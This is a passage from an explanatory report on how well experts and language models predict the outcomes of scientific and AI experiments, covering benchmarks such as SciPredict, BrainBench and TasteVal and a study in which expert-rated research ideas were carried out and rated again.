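| All | 405 | 82 | 20% | 23% |

With the background facts, accuracy on the questions rated most predictable rose to 80%. If experts can sort questions this well, their forecasts are useful despite the low average. A laboratory could skip the 49 experiments with the most predictable results, with about 12 of those predictions being wrong, and spend its money on the other 356. Without the ratings, it would have 405 forecasts, four out of five of them wrong, and no way to tell which were right.

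Only 12% of the questions are at the top level, but they supply almost half of the correct answers. On all the others, the experts were right 13% of the time. Forecasts are also least needed at the top level, because a result that an expert can work out in advance often follows from earlier work. In a sample answer about particle collisions, the expert rated the result as very feasible to predict and cited an earlier measurement from the same detector. An idea that is new in an important way will more often resemble the 200 questions at the two lowest levels, where the experts were right 5% of the time.

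There is also reason to doubt that the experts knew their own accuracy as well as the table suggests. The pattern was much weaker when they rated their confidence in their answers instead of how predictable the result was. Accuracy rose only from 12% at the lowest confidence level to 30% at the highest, which they chose for only 20 answers. Many of the 37 correct answers at the top level of predictability must therefore have come from experts who were not fully confident in them, which is odd if they thought the result was easy to foresee.

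The experts' accuracy at the bottom of the table is also strangely low. If a third of the 200 least predictable questions were multiple choice, guessing on those alone would have produced about 17 correct answers, but the experts had only 10 in total. The question writers based the wrong options on reasonable but mistaken assumptions, which may have misled people who knew the field. Hindsight may also have affected some ratings. The sample responses list the predictability rating after both of the expert's answers, so an expert who had seen the published result by then could have rated the question differently.

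The ratings are still informative, because they also predict which questions the models got right. Claude Opus 4.5 was right about four times as often on the questions rated most predictable as on those rated least predictable. The models' own ratings were far less useful. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model, rated its confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on almost every question but was right about a quarter of the time.

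Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the experts on questions the experts considered hard to predict, and much worse on those they considered easy. Using the experts' answers for the 49 most predictable questions and the model's for the rest would have been correct about 26% of the time, compared with 20% for the experts alone and 23% for the model alone. This combination was chosen after the results were known, so it would need testing on new questions.

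SciPredict also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but companies have since released stronger models than those it tested. Newer models would probably do better, since scores on SciPredict correlated at 0.46 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of very difficult questions. The 26% describes how older models did and doesn't show the limit of what AI can forecast.

### Real and altered abstracts

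Language models beat experts on BrainBench, a test of neuroscience forecasting from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). Each question shows two versions of the abstract of a recent *Journal of Neuroscience* paper, the original and one with altered results. The 171 neuroscientists who took the test picked the original 63% of the time, while the language models averaged 81%. A model trained further on neuroscience papers did better still.

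The researchers measured each version's perplexity, which is how improbable the text is given the model's training text, rather than asking the models to explain their choices. They counted the version with lower perplexity as the model's answer and used the difference in perplexity between the two versions as its confidence. More confident answers were more often correct, for both the models and the neuroscientists. A model's confidence can therefore be useful on one test and not on another, depending partly on whether researchers calculate it from the model's probabilities or ask the model to state it.

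Picking the original abstract in BrainBench is easier than forecasting a result, because test-takers see the correct outcome on the page and don't have to think of the possible outcomes themselves. The rest of the abstract can also contain clues that someone judging an idea before the experiment wouldn't have, because the authors wrote it after they knew the results. Their description of the background may lead up to what they found, and an altered result may fit it less well.

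*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that language models trained on scientific text written backward also did very well on BrainBench. A model can therefore score high without reading an abstract as a scientist would. The models may have learned real regularities about the brain, which would still be present in reversed text, or regularities in how neuroscientists write about their findings. Only the first would help much in judging an experiment that nobody has written up.

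SciPredict tested how much it helps to see the right answer by removing the options from its multiple-choice questions and asking models to write out their predictions. Nearly all the models were less accurate on the same experiments without the options. SciPredict did not repeat this comparison with the experts, but the neuroscientists' 63% probably also overstates how often they could have predicted the results without seeing them.

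## Experts and language models predicting AI experiments

Forecasts are easier to check in AI research than in most sciences, because most experiments end in a score on a public benchmark and many take only hours to run. Some researchers have collected results from papers and asked judges to guess which method performed better. Others have run new experiments and compared the outcomes with forecasts.

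### Forty-five pairs of ideas

Wen and colleagues, whose panels of specialists did about as well as chance, built their test from papers at leading AI conferences. A language model listed the methods each paper compared, then summarized each method without its results. Papers often describe their baselines briefly and unflatteringly, so the model summarized each baseline from the paper that introduced it. Wen and colleagues paired only methods tested in the same paper, because results from different papers may reflect different settings. They also dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

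Students then checked the pairs against the original papers over four rounds. They found errors in 11% of the pairs they reviewed in the first round and 2.5% in the last. This left 1,585 pairs for testing, each with at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, the training data cutoff of the team's main language model. Another 6,000 older pairs were available for training. Wen and colleagues' NeurIPS 2025 abstract gives the same counts.

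The experts judged 45 pairs from this test set, covering five topics, with five researchers assigned to each topic. About two thirds of the 25 researchers had published on their assigned topic. The experts typically spent nine minutes on a pair, and they explained each choice.

| Judge | Pairs right, out of 45 | Accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% | 34% to 63% |
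| Best expert on each topic, picked afterwards | 27 | 60.0% | – |
| Fine-tuned language model | 29 | 64.4% | 50% to 78% |

With 45 pairs, the margin of error for a judge near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 45) = 0.146

or about 15 points either way. One conclusion survives this margin easily. If the panels were really right 70% of the time, they would have got 22 or fewer pairs right less than 1% of the time, so on pairs like these, experts are at best modestly better than guessing. The model's advantage over the experts is much less certain. Two equally good judges who made their mistakes independently would differ by seven or more pairs about 15% of the time. Even the model's lead over chance is borderline, since someone tossing a coin would get at least 29 right about 4% of the time.

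The 60.0% accuracy for the best expert on each topic is no evidence of individual skill. Each expert judged only about nine pairs, and Wen and colleagues picked the best experts using the same answers that produced the 60.0%. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs, the luckiest would be right about 69% of the time on average. The experts' answers overlapped more than coin tosses do, which lowers the expected best score somewhat but doesn't change the conclusion. Finding a good forecaster would require many more pairs per person and a second set of pairs to confirm the choice.

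The comparison was slightly unfair to the model. It judged every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and got credit only if it chose the correct idea both times, while the experts answered only once.

The 45 pairs were also harder than most. The same model was right on 77% of all 1,585 test pairs, and Wen and colleagues describe the smaller set as challenging. Experts might therefore do better than 48.9% on the full set, but nobody has tested them on it.

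### The advantage of being new

Authors seldom publish a new method that loses to its baselines, so when a pair compares a paper's own method with an older one, the newer one usually wins. A judge who can recognize the new method can score well without understanding why it works. The experts could have used this shortcut too, but they scored at chance, so either they couldn't tell which idea was new or few of the 45 pairs compared a paper's own method with an older one.

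Wen and colleagues checked whether their model relied on such shortcuts. Its accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't make it more likely to pick them. They then had a language model suggest other features that might reveal the winner, such as being tailored to a specific task, and tested 289 of them. On average, the forecasting model was right 81.3% of the time when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. Surface features probably explain some, but not most, of its accuracy. The experts often chose the more mathematically complex idea even when it had lost.

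Nearly all of the model's skill came from training on past outcomes. GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model it was built on, scored 51.9% before this training and 77% after it, with the same access to earlier papers. An older model, GPT-3.5, improved only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering removed the benefit, leaving accuracy at 48%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning used for training was poor because the untrained model had written it.

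A model that has learned from thousands of papers which methods win may partly have learned how published comparisons turn out, so the best check is to test it on unpublished ideas. Wen and colleagues tested such a model on 33 pairs, each made up of a new method and its baseline, from an experiment in which Si and colleagues had researchers carry out new ideas. The model was right on 21 pairs (63.6%). This is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, and the margin of error runs from 47% to 80%. All the ideas were also about prompting, or finding better ways to word instructions to a language model. If most of the new methods had failed, a judge who always chose the baseline would have scored well too.

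### Larger tests of newer models

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* repeated the approach in May 2026 with pairs from public leaderboards. Its main model has 8 billion parameters, which makes it small enough to run on a single graphics chip. After training on past outcomes, it did much better than GPT-5, but only on pairs similar to those it had trained on:

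| Test | Pairs | Small trained model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing leaderboards | 869 | 77.1% | 61.1% |
| Other fields, with results from 2024 or later | 705 | 45.7% | 46.0% |

These scores also count a pair as correct only if the model gives the right answer in both orders. A model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%, so a score below 50% can still reflect some skill. Suppose a model is right in both orders on 46% of pairs, wrong in both on 34%, and changes its answer with the order on the other 20%. If it settled the inconsistent pairs by coin toss, it would be right on 56% overall. For the same reason, the untrained models that Wen and colleagues described as no better than guessing may have been somewhat better.

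The small model may have lost its lead on the second test because the fields were different and the pairs included close results, which the first test had left out. The first test also drew on papers from the same years as the training pairs, and the models could have read about some of those papers before the test. The small model's 77.1% on the first test is therefore weaker evidence that it can predict results than it appears. The same model scored 63.4% on the pairs collected by Wen and colleagues.

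Another version of the model did best on both unfamiliar sets, with 49.1% and 67.5%. Its explanations were often superficial. It sometimes picked an idea for being "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

GPT-5 did no better when the difference between the two ideas was large. It was right on 62% of the pairs with the closest results and 56% of the pairs with the widest gaps, though there were only 91 of those pairs. The small trained model improved from 71% to 85%, as we would expect if it can detect real differences.

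Judging finished code may be no easier than judging descriptions. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, tested two language models on 18,438 pairs of complete programs written by AI agents for 26 machine-learning tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the higher-scoring program 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. Always choosing the more complex program would have been right 50.8% of the time. The models' stated confidence tracked their accuracy, unlike that of most models in SciPredict. But for longer lists of programs, the correlation between predicted and true rank was only about 0.23.

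As with ideas, training a model on outcomes seems to improve its predictions. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model trained to predict what a machine-learning program will do when it runs. The model was more accurate than much larger general-purpose models on 1,700 programs outside its training data.

### Predicting the size of an effect

The most recent test, *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), uses stronger models. It started from working solutions to eight small machine-learning problems, such as estimating taxi fares. Three language models proposed and carried out 288 changes to these solutions, of which 269 gave usable results. Five models then predicted the score each change would produce, rather than only picking a winner.

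Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would go up or down for 82% of the changes, compared with 69% for the weakest model, Kimi K3. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 49% of the variance in the results, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.70. Bansal and colleagues estimate that if a research team could try only one change from a large pool, following Opus 5.5's first choice would give about 70% of the best change's advantage over the average change.

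To get a mixture of good and bad outcomes, Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to be plausible proposals that would make the score worse. About two thirds of the changes meant to help did improve the score, but only about 43% of all the changes did, so always predicting a decline would have been right about 57% of the time. Opus 5.5 clearly beat that with 82%, but part of its task was to recognize ideas that another model had chosen because they would probably fail, and a laboratory's list of candidates contains few of those.

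Some outcomes could be predicted from the description alone. In one problem, a program had to predict whether people who asked for a free pizza online would receive one. A proposed change told the program whether the giver's name was known, which presumably gives away the answer, since only successful requests have a giver. Opus 5.5 predicted the large improvement almost exactly, while Kimi K3 predicted a decline. Even the best model mispredicted other outcomes. A change to a program for identifying dog breeds was supposed to make it worse, but its score rose by almost as much as Opus 5.5 had predicted it would fall, which was a large amount.

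Bansal and colleagues also conclude that every model underestimated large effects. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted a move of about 1.2 on average. Any sensible forecaster with imperfect information shows this pattern, because hedging toward the average reduces the error. We can check whether Opus 5.5 hedged too much by asking what happened when it predicted a large effect. The slope of its predictions against the results was 0.61, and the slopes in the two directions multiply to R², so the slope of the results against its predictions was

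0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80

When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the real change averaged about 0.8 standard deviations, so its predictions were slightly too extreme. Even so, its forecast for the rare idea with a very large effect is likely to be moderate.

The models also had much more information than an expert has when judging a bare idea. They were given the existing solution's complete code and score, along with the exact code of the change. When Bansal and colleagues showed only a description of the change instead of its code, the three strongest models made worse predictions, though most of the differences were within the margin of error. Even then, the models could read the program that the change would modify. The experiments were also small, with a limit of 15 minutes each, and Bansal and colleagues did not ask human experts to make the same forecasts. Comparing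 the 82% with the experts' 48.9% therefore doesn't show how far ahead models are.

### Choosing experiments with feedback

A researcher who can run experiments doesn't need to predict each result accurately. Suppose 20% of the ideas in a pool work. Someone with no foresight who can test only one idea has a 20% chance of success. If they can test ten, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Someone whose foresight doubles the success rate of each pick would have a 40% chance with one idea and a 99% chance with ten. With ten tests, foresight therefore adds only about 10 percentage points to the chance of success, though it can still save time and money.

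In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) measured how much small pilot experiments help a language model choose which programs to run. Their AI agent worked on 20 machine-learning tasks for 24 hours each. At every step it wrote 15 candidate programs and ran one of them. When the choice was random, the agent's average score was 0.684, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. When a language model chose without running the candidates, though it could see the scores of earlier programs, the average rose to 0.711. When the model could first run pilots, the average rose to 0.729, even though the pilots used up some of the 24 hours. Running every candidate without counting the time, and keeping the one with the best trial score, would have given 0.748. Choosing without pilots achieved about 40% of that possible improvement over random choice, and choosing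 with pilots about 70%.

The strongest evidence that AI can match experts in research judgment comes from AI research itself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended AI research tasks and recruited 24 experts, at least two per task. Each expert or model had up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip. The experts and models decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same AI coding agent did all the programming, to separate skill at choosing experiments from skill at writing code.

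Jaffe and Sherburn compared everyone with the best attempt by a human expert at each task. If that attempt needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model counts as twice as efficient. Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. It declined one task, but comparing everyone on only the other seven gives almost the same result.

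Some features of the comparison favored the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn kept only the best human attempt per task but averaged each model's results over six attempts. The experts' attempts also cost about $9,100 each, including their pay, compared with about $280 for Opus 5.5. Other features favored the models. The experts could not use AI to design experiments, although many researchers now do, and the tasks gave quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

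A separate test shows that models can be good at choosing experiments without being good at predicting their results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts at four of the tasks, given the results that came before each one. They measured each error relative to how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next in that attempt. Predicting that the next score would equal the last one gave an average error of 0.61. Because results vary randomly between repeated runs, even a perfect forecaster would have an average error of at least 0.21. The best models' average error was only about halfway from 0.61 to 0.21. If progress continues at the same rate, models will close 90% of that gap around October 2030.

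So models can use experiments more efficiently than the best available expert while predicting individual results with large errors. They can recover from a bad guess by running another experiment. Someone deciding whether to fund or withhold an untried idea can't do that, and TasteVal provides little evidence about how well that person would do.

TasteVal also fixed the problem in advance, so it doesn't measure skill at deciding which problems are worth solving. TASTE, the collection of AI safety proposals from Anthropic, comes closer to measuring that skill, but it scores models against researchers' preferences. TasteVal's tasks also didn't call for much originality. A language model classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a main component that was absent from earlier research. None of the experts' submissions had such a component either, and most of them also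 combined existing methods.

### Whether the reported winner really won

All these tests count a judge as wrong when the judge disagrees with a measured result, but the result itself may be wrong, partly because of chance. Training usually starts from random numbers, so repeating it gives a slightly different score. In TasteVal, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any smaller improvement, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so part of the variance that Opus 5.5 failed to explain may be unpredictable noise. Who writes the code matters less, since two models that implemented the same 66 changes got similar results for 58 of them.

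A more serious problem with published comparisons is that authors have good reasons to adjust their own method carefully and less reason to do the same for its competitors, so a new method can win because its baseline was weak. Retests suggest that this is common. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested many published changes to the transformer, the design behind most chatbots, in one shared setup. Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that did were mostly either minor or first developed in the same code that the team used for the retest. The success of changes developed in that code suggests that some methods work only with particular implementation details, which a one-page description of the idea would probably leave out.

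New optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, have also shown smaller gains when retested. Papers had reported that they could train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Kaiyue Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned and compared ten optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. The best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. Some rankings also reversed during training, so which optimizer came out best could depend on when the researchers stopped.

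Errors like these affect forecasting scores in two ways. Random errors pull every score toward 50%. If a judge picks the truly better idea with probability a, and the recorded winner is correct with probability q, the judge's measured accuracy will be

a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

With 15% of the winners recorded wrongly, a judge who is right 70% of the time would score 64%. Random errors can't lower a good judge's score to chance unless the records themselves are no more accurate than chance, so they don't account for the experts' score of 48.9%.

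Errors that consistently favor new methods could affect experts and models differently. An expert who rightly doubts that a new optimizer beats AdamW would lose a point if the paper reports that it does. A model trained on published results would learn to predict the reported win and gain a point. The gap between experts and models on published pairs could therefore partly reflect how well each predicts what papers report. The 33 unpublished pairs mostly avoid this problem because the researchers who ran those experiments were testing other people's ideas, but 33 pairs are too few to settle the question.

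### Methods that work only at large scale

An accurate retest on a small model can also mislead researchers about a larger one. The optimizers' advantage shrank as models grew, but other methods become more useful with size. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked models to write out intermediate steps before answering. This helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, and often made smaller ones less accurate. A researcher who had tested the idea on a small model would have had good reason to drop it, yet step-by-step reasoning later became central to the strongest AI systems.

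Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that such dependence on scale explains much of the field's progress. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold improvement. Most of the rest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing.

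Whether an idea works can therefore depend on the size of the model, so two experts who disagree may both be right, each at a different size. A forecast needs to state the scale as well as the measure of success. The newest forecasting tests cover only small experiments, with runs of up to 15 minutes for Bansal and colleagues and 40 hours on a single chip for TasteVal. They give little direct evidence about how well experts or language models can predict which ideas will matter in the largest training runs, where experiments cost the most and forecasts would be most valuable.

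## Ideas rated first and carried out afterwards

Most of the AI forecasts described so far concerned changes to existing code or ideas taken from published papers. A more direct test is to have experts rate untried ideas and then have other researchers carry them out. Si and colleagues ran such a test. They asked experts to rate ideas in 2024, and in 2025 they published the results of carrying out 43 of them.

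### The ratings

In the first stage, 49 language-processing researchers each wrote one idea for a new prompting method. They chose from seven topics, including factuality, coding and social bias. Prompting projects need little computing power, which made it practical to carry out the ideas later. Seventy-nine researchers, 24 of whom had also written ideas, reviewed the proposals.

The competing ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model released in 2024. The model searched for related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, but all but about 200 of these were near-duplicates. It then ranked the ideas by comparing them in pairs. Reviewers saw 49 of its top-ranked ideas and 49 that Si had picked by hand from its output, with 17 ideas in both sets.

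Si and colleagues tried to get reviewers to judge the ideas and not the topics or the writing. For each topic a researcher chose, the model also supplied an idea. The researchers and the model filled in the same template, from a problem statement to a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in a uniform style, and Si checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human and model ideas apart were right 50% of the time.

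Reviewers rated the model's top-ranked ideas as more novel than the human ones, with average scores of 5.64 and 4.84 out of 10. This difference was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The model's lead in expected effectiveness was smaller, 5.47 to 5.13, and could be due to chance. The human ideas may not have been the writers' best work. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

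The reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, 56.1% of the time on the test described earlier. The spread of their scores also suggests low agreement. Individual scores for the expected effectiveness of human ideas had a standard deviation of 1.76, and each idea had about 2.4 reviews. If the scores had nothing to do with which idea a reviewer was reading, the ideas' average scores would have a standard deviation of

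1.76 / √2.4 = 1.14

The actual figure was also 1.14. The averages for the model's top-ranked ideas varied somewhat more than this calculation predicts (1.23 instead of 1.06), and the averages for the hand-picked ideas varied slightly less. Together, these figures suggest that the reliability of effectiveness forecasts was about 0.1 for one reviewer's score and about 0.2 for an idea's average score.

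### Carrying out the ideas

For the second stage, Si and colleagues recruited 66 researchers, of whom 43 finished. Each named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a person or the model had written it. The finished projects covered 24 model ideas and 19 human ones. The researchers had three months and earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. They could change experimental details, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method.

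Each researcher wrote a four-page paper. A panel of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code. They scored the two groups almost identically on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, so careless execution of the model ideas is unlikely to explain the results. However, the researchers spent less time on the model ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the other group.

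| Average score out of 10 | Model ideas before | Model ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The model ideas lost their lead on every measure. In both groups, the average effectiveness score ended up between 3 (on par with existing methods) and 5 (mixed results).

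### Why the drops differ significantly but the final scores do not

The effectiveness scores of model ideas fell by 1.88 points and those of human ideas by 0.05. This difference in drops is statistically significant (p = 0.003). The difference in final effectiveness is not significant when each idea counts once (p = 0.27). Both results can be right because the first difference is much larger. The model ideas started 1.17 points ahead and finished 0.66 points behind, and the difference in drops adds these together:

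1.17 + 0.66 = 1.83

The published p-values imply that the 1.83 has only slightly more random error than the 0.66, although it is nearly three times as large.

Human ideas scored significantly higher on effectiveness (4.84 compared with 4.12, p = 0.01) when Si and colleagues counted each review separately. But counting by idea is safer, because four reviews of one paper all depend on how one project turned out and so aren't independent evidence.

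The difference between how far model ideas and human ideas fell is probably exaggerated too. Among all the first-stage ideas, model ideas scored only about 0.4 points higher than human ideas on expected effectiveness. Among the ideas that researchers finished carrying out, the gap was 1.17 points, because that sample included model ideas with unusually high scores and human ideas with unusually low ones. When scores are this unreliable, unusual ones tend to move back towards the average when measured again. Measured from the averages for all first-stage ideas, model ideas fell by about 1.4 points and human ideas by 0.3. That difference of about 1.1 points is on the borderline of statistical significance.

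### Did the better-rated ideas do better?

To judge whether reviewers could tell good ideas from bad ones, we need the correlation between ideas' scores before and after execution, which Si and colleagues report in an appendix. A fall in average scores isn't enough, because the original ratings would still have ranked the ideas perfectly if every idea had lost exactly two points.

These correlations are imprecise because there are so few ideas. We calculate the 95% confidence interval for a correlation r across n ideas by converting r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), adding and subtracting 1.96 / √(n − 3), and converting both results back to correlations. The margin on the z scale is 0.43 for the 24 model ideas and 0.49 for the 19 human ideas.

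| Score | Correlation for model ideas | 95% interval | Correlation for human ideas | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.42 to 0.39 | −0.08 | −0.52 to 0.38 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | −0.64 to 0.09 | 0.21 | −0.27 to 0.60 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | −0.25 to 0.54 | 0.02 | −0.44 to 0.47 |
| Overall | −0.09 | −0.48 to 0.32 | 0.16 | −0.32 to 0.57 |

None of the eight correlations differs significantly from zero. Combining the two groups narrows the intervals somewhat and gives correlations of 0.11 for effectiveness (interval −0.21 to 0.41) and 0.02 for the overall score (interval −0.30 to 0.33).

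If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.11 means that the more effective of two ideas would have the higher reviewer score about 54% of the time (interval 43% to 63%). Wen and colleagues, using a different method, found a similar accuracy of 48.9% for expert panels judging pairs of published ideas.

These figures describe choices between two model ideas or two human ideas. Reviewers choosing from a mixed list would have done worse, because they had preferred the model ideas, which scored lower once carried out. Across all 43 ideas, the correlation for effectiveness was about zero, according to a rough reconstruction from the published averages and p-values.

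Having so few reviewers per idea would have kept the correlation low even if experts' shared opinion were accurate. The average score before execution had a reliability of only about 0.2. The final effectiveness scores were much more consistent, since reviewers could see the results and each project had about four reviews. Their reliability was probably around 0.8, which also means that the ideas really did differ in how well they worked. The highest correlation we could expect is therefore about

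√(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4

This is close to the top of the interval for effectiveness. The experiment therefore shows that two or three reviewers are poor at predicting which ideas will work. A panel of 20 might still do much better, since averaging many forecasts helped a great deal in the key-pressing experiment.

The results also depended on who carried out each idea. Only one researcher tried each idea, and someone else might have made a failed method work. The reliability of 0.8 doesn't account for this, because it only measures how closely reviewers of the same paper agreed.

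The 23 researchers who dropped out could have affected the correlations as well. One had an idea too vague to carry out, and Si and colleagues say the others left for personal reasons. But people abandon a project more easily when it is going badly. If some of the 23 quit partly for that reason, the sample lost some of its worst ideas, and the narrower range of quality would have lowered the correlations.

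All the ideas were also prompting methods that one person could test within three months. Experts may find it easier to judge ideas in a field where a well-tested theory rules some out, or where the ideas differ more in quality.

### What the reviewers missed

Many reviewers who saw only the ideas assumed they would work. One thought that a method called Adaptive Confidence-Guided Prompting would deserve publication "if the experiments show significant improvements". A score given on that basis measures how valuable the idea would be if it worked, and leaves out the chance that it won't. Almost all reviewers of the executed ideas discussed the measured results, and their scores often depended heavily on them.

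Reviewers also overlooked practical problems. Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting, a model-written idea for adapting answers to different cultures, called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate the answers. One reviewer of the proposal thought this evaluation could be "a major contribution". But two of the proposed datasets were unusable because they lacked the necessary social information. The researcher who carried out the idea also replaced the human raters with a language model to save time and money. A reviewer of the completed project complained that without human ratings it was hard to tell whether the answers had improved.

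Six of the 24 model ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, and none of the human ideas did. But this explains little of the overall drop, since the effectiveness scores of the model ideas still fell by 1.92 points when those six were excluded.

Reviewers who saw only the idea almost never mentioned missing baselines or heavy computation, even when the description made the amount of computation clear. Adaptive Contextual Pruning, another model-written idea, is a method for summarizing long documents. After every 100 tokens (short pieces of text) of the summary, the model stops to rate how relevant each part of the document is. A reviewer of the finished project criticized it for needing a great deal of computation. According to the paper, it did about as well as giving the model the whole document.

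Reviewers underrated some ideas too. One human-written proposal used several copies of a language model to make a chatbot act as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge. One copy spotted questions on forbidden topics, another deflected them, and another checked the answer before the user saw it. Reviewers of the proposal gave it 4.0 for expected effectiveness. In the experiments, the system cut a model's accuracy on dangerous biology questions from 71% to 26%, about the same as guessing among four options. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 61% to 58%. Reviewers of the finished project gave it 7.0 for effectiveness, but its overall score rose only from 4.5 to 5.3.

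### Newer models, judged by resemblance or preference

The AI-generated ideas in both stages came from a 2024 model. Several comparisons from 2026 use newer models, but most measure how closely AI-generated ideas resemble human research or which ideas people prefer, rather than whether the ideas work.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared the kinds of ideas that people and models produce. They took 11,683 published papers, identified a few earlier works that each had built on, and asked nine models to propose a new idea from the same earlier works. Between 47% and 64% of the model ideas tried to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the human ideas. This shows that the models favored a narrower range of ideas, but not whether those ideas were worse, because nobody tested them.

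In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research, then compared more than 90,000 model proposals with papers published in 2026. As a benchmark, they measured how similar the 2026 papers were to one another. The models reached about 26% of that level for the works they cited and 18% for the ideas themselves. They matched researchers' problems and motivations much more often than their methods. However, resemblance is a poor measure of quality, since Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but its proposals received the lowest ratings from reviewers.

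Those ratings came from 11 experts who assessed 192 documents, half of them model proposals and half 2026 papers. They rated expected success at 71 out of 100 for the papers and 50 for the model proposals. Proposals that matched no human paper scored 47, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. But nobody carried out the proposals, and the execution study gives little reason to trust ratings of expected success as forecasts.

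The comparison also favored the papers, because published ideas have usually worked at least in part and their authors had already seen the results. The reviewers labeled 86% of the model proposals as AI-written, compared with 39% of the papers, so some reviewers may have marked proposals down for seeming AI-written. None of the six models was among the strongest available in late 2026.

Newer models do better when graders judge their study designs. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist, without knowing which were which. GPT-4's designs won 9% of the comparisons, but almost all the leading models released since January 2026 won most of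 theirs. The Chinese news report *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026) puts the win rate of OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at 93%.

The models did less well when graders chose the proposal that would teach them more about an important question. According to the same news report, only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder on this measure. But Hall and Myers found that the human graders did not consistently agree about the quality of the questions, so it is unclear what a higher score would mean. An attractive design can also fail in practice, for example because the necessary records don't exist.

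Other collections of expert judgments have the same limitation. *Ideation Arena* (2026) provides more than 6,000 pairs of ideas with experts' preferences, and Baig and colleagues' collection of AI safety proposals also includes researchers' preferences. Both can be used to test whether a model's preferences match those of experts, but a model that matched them perfectly would also repeat their mistakes.

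### Systems that test their own ideas

Another approach is to let a computer carry out the ideas. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system in which language models propose ideas, write the code and run the experiments. They measured actual results, as Jaffe and Sherburn did when they let experts and models choose experiments on fixed problems. The two tasks were to improve how a small model is trained to solve math problems and to train a small language model to a target level of performance in as little time as possible.

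The system proposed ideas in up to ten rounds, using the results of earlier rounds to guide later ones:

| | Starting method | Best result from the system | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in math came from students in a Stanford course who had the same assignment. The training-time record came from a public competition, which the system was far from winning. These experiments used models from 2025, so stronger models would probably do better now.

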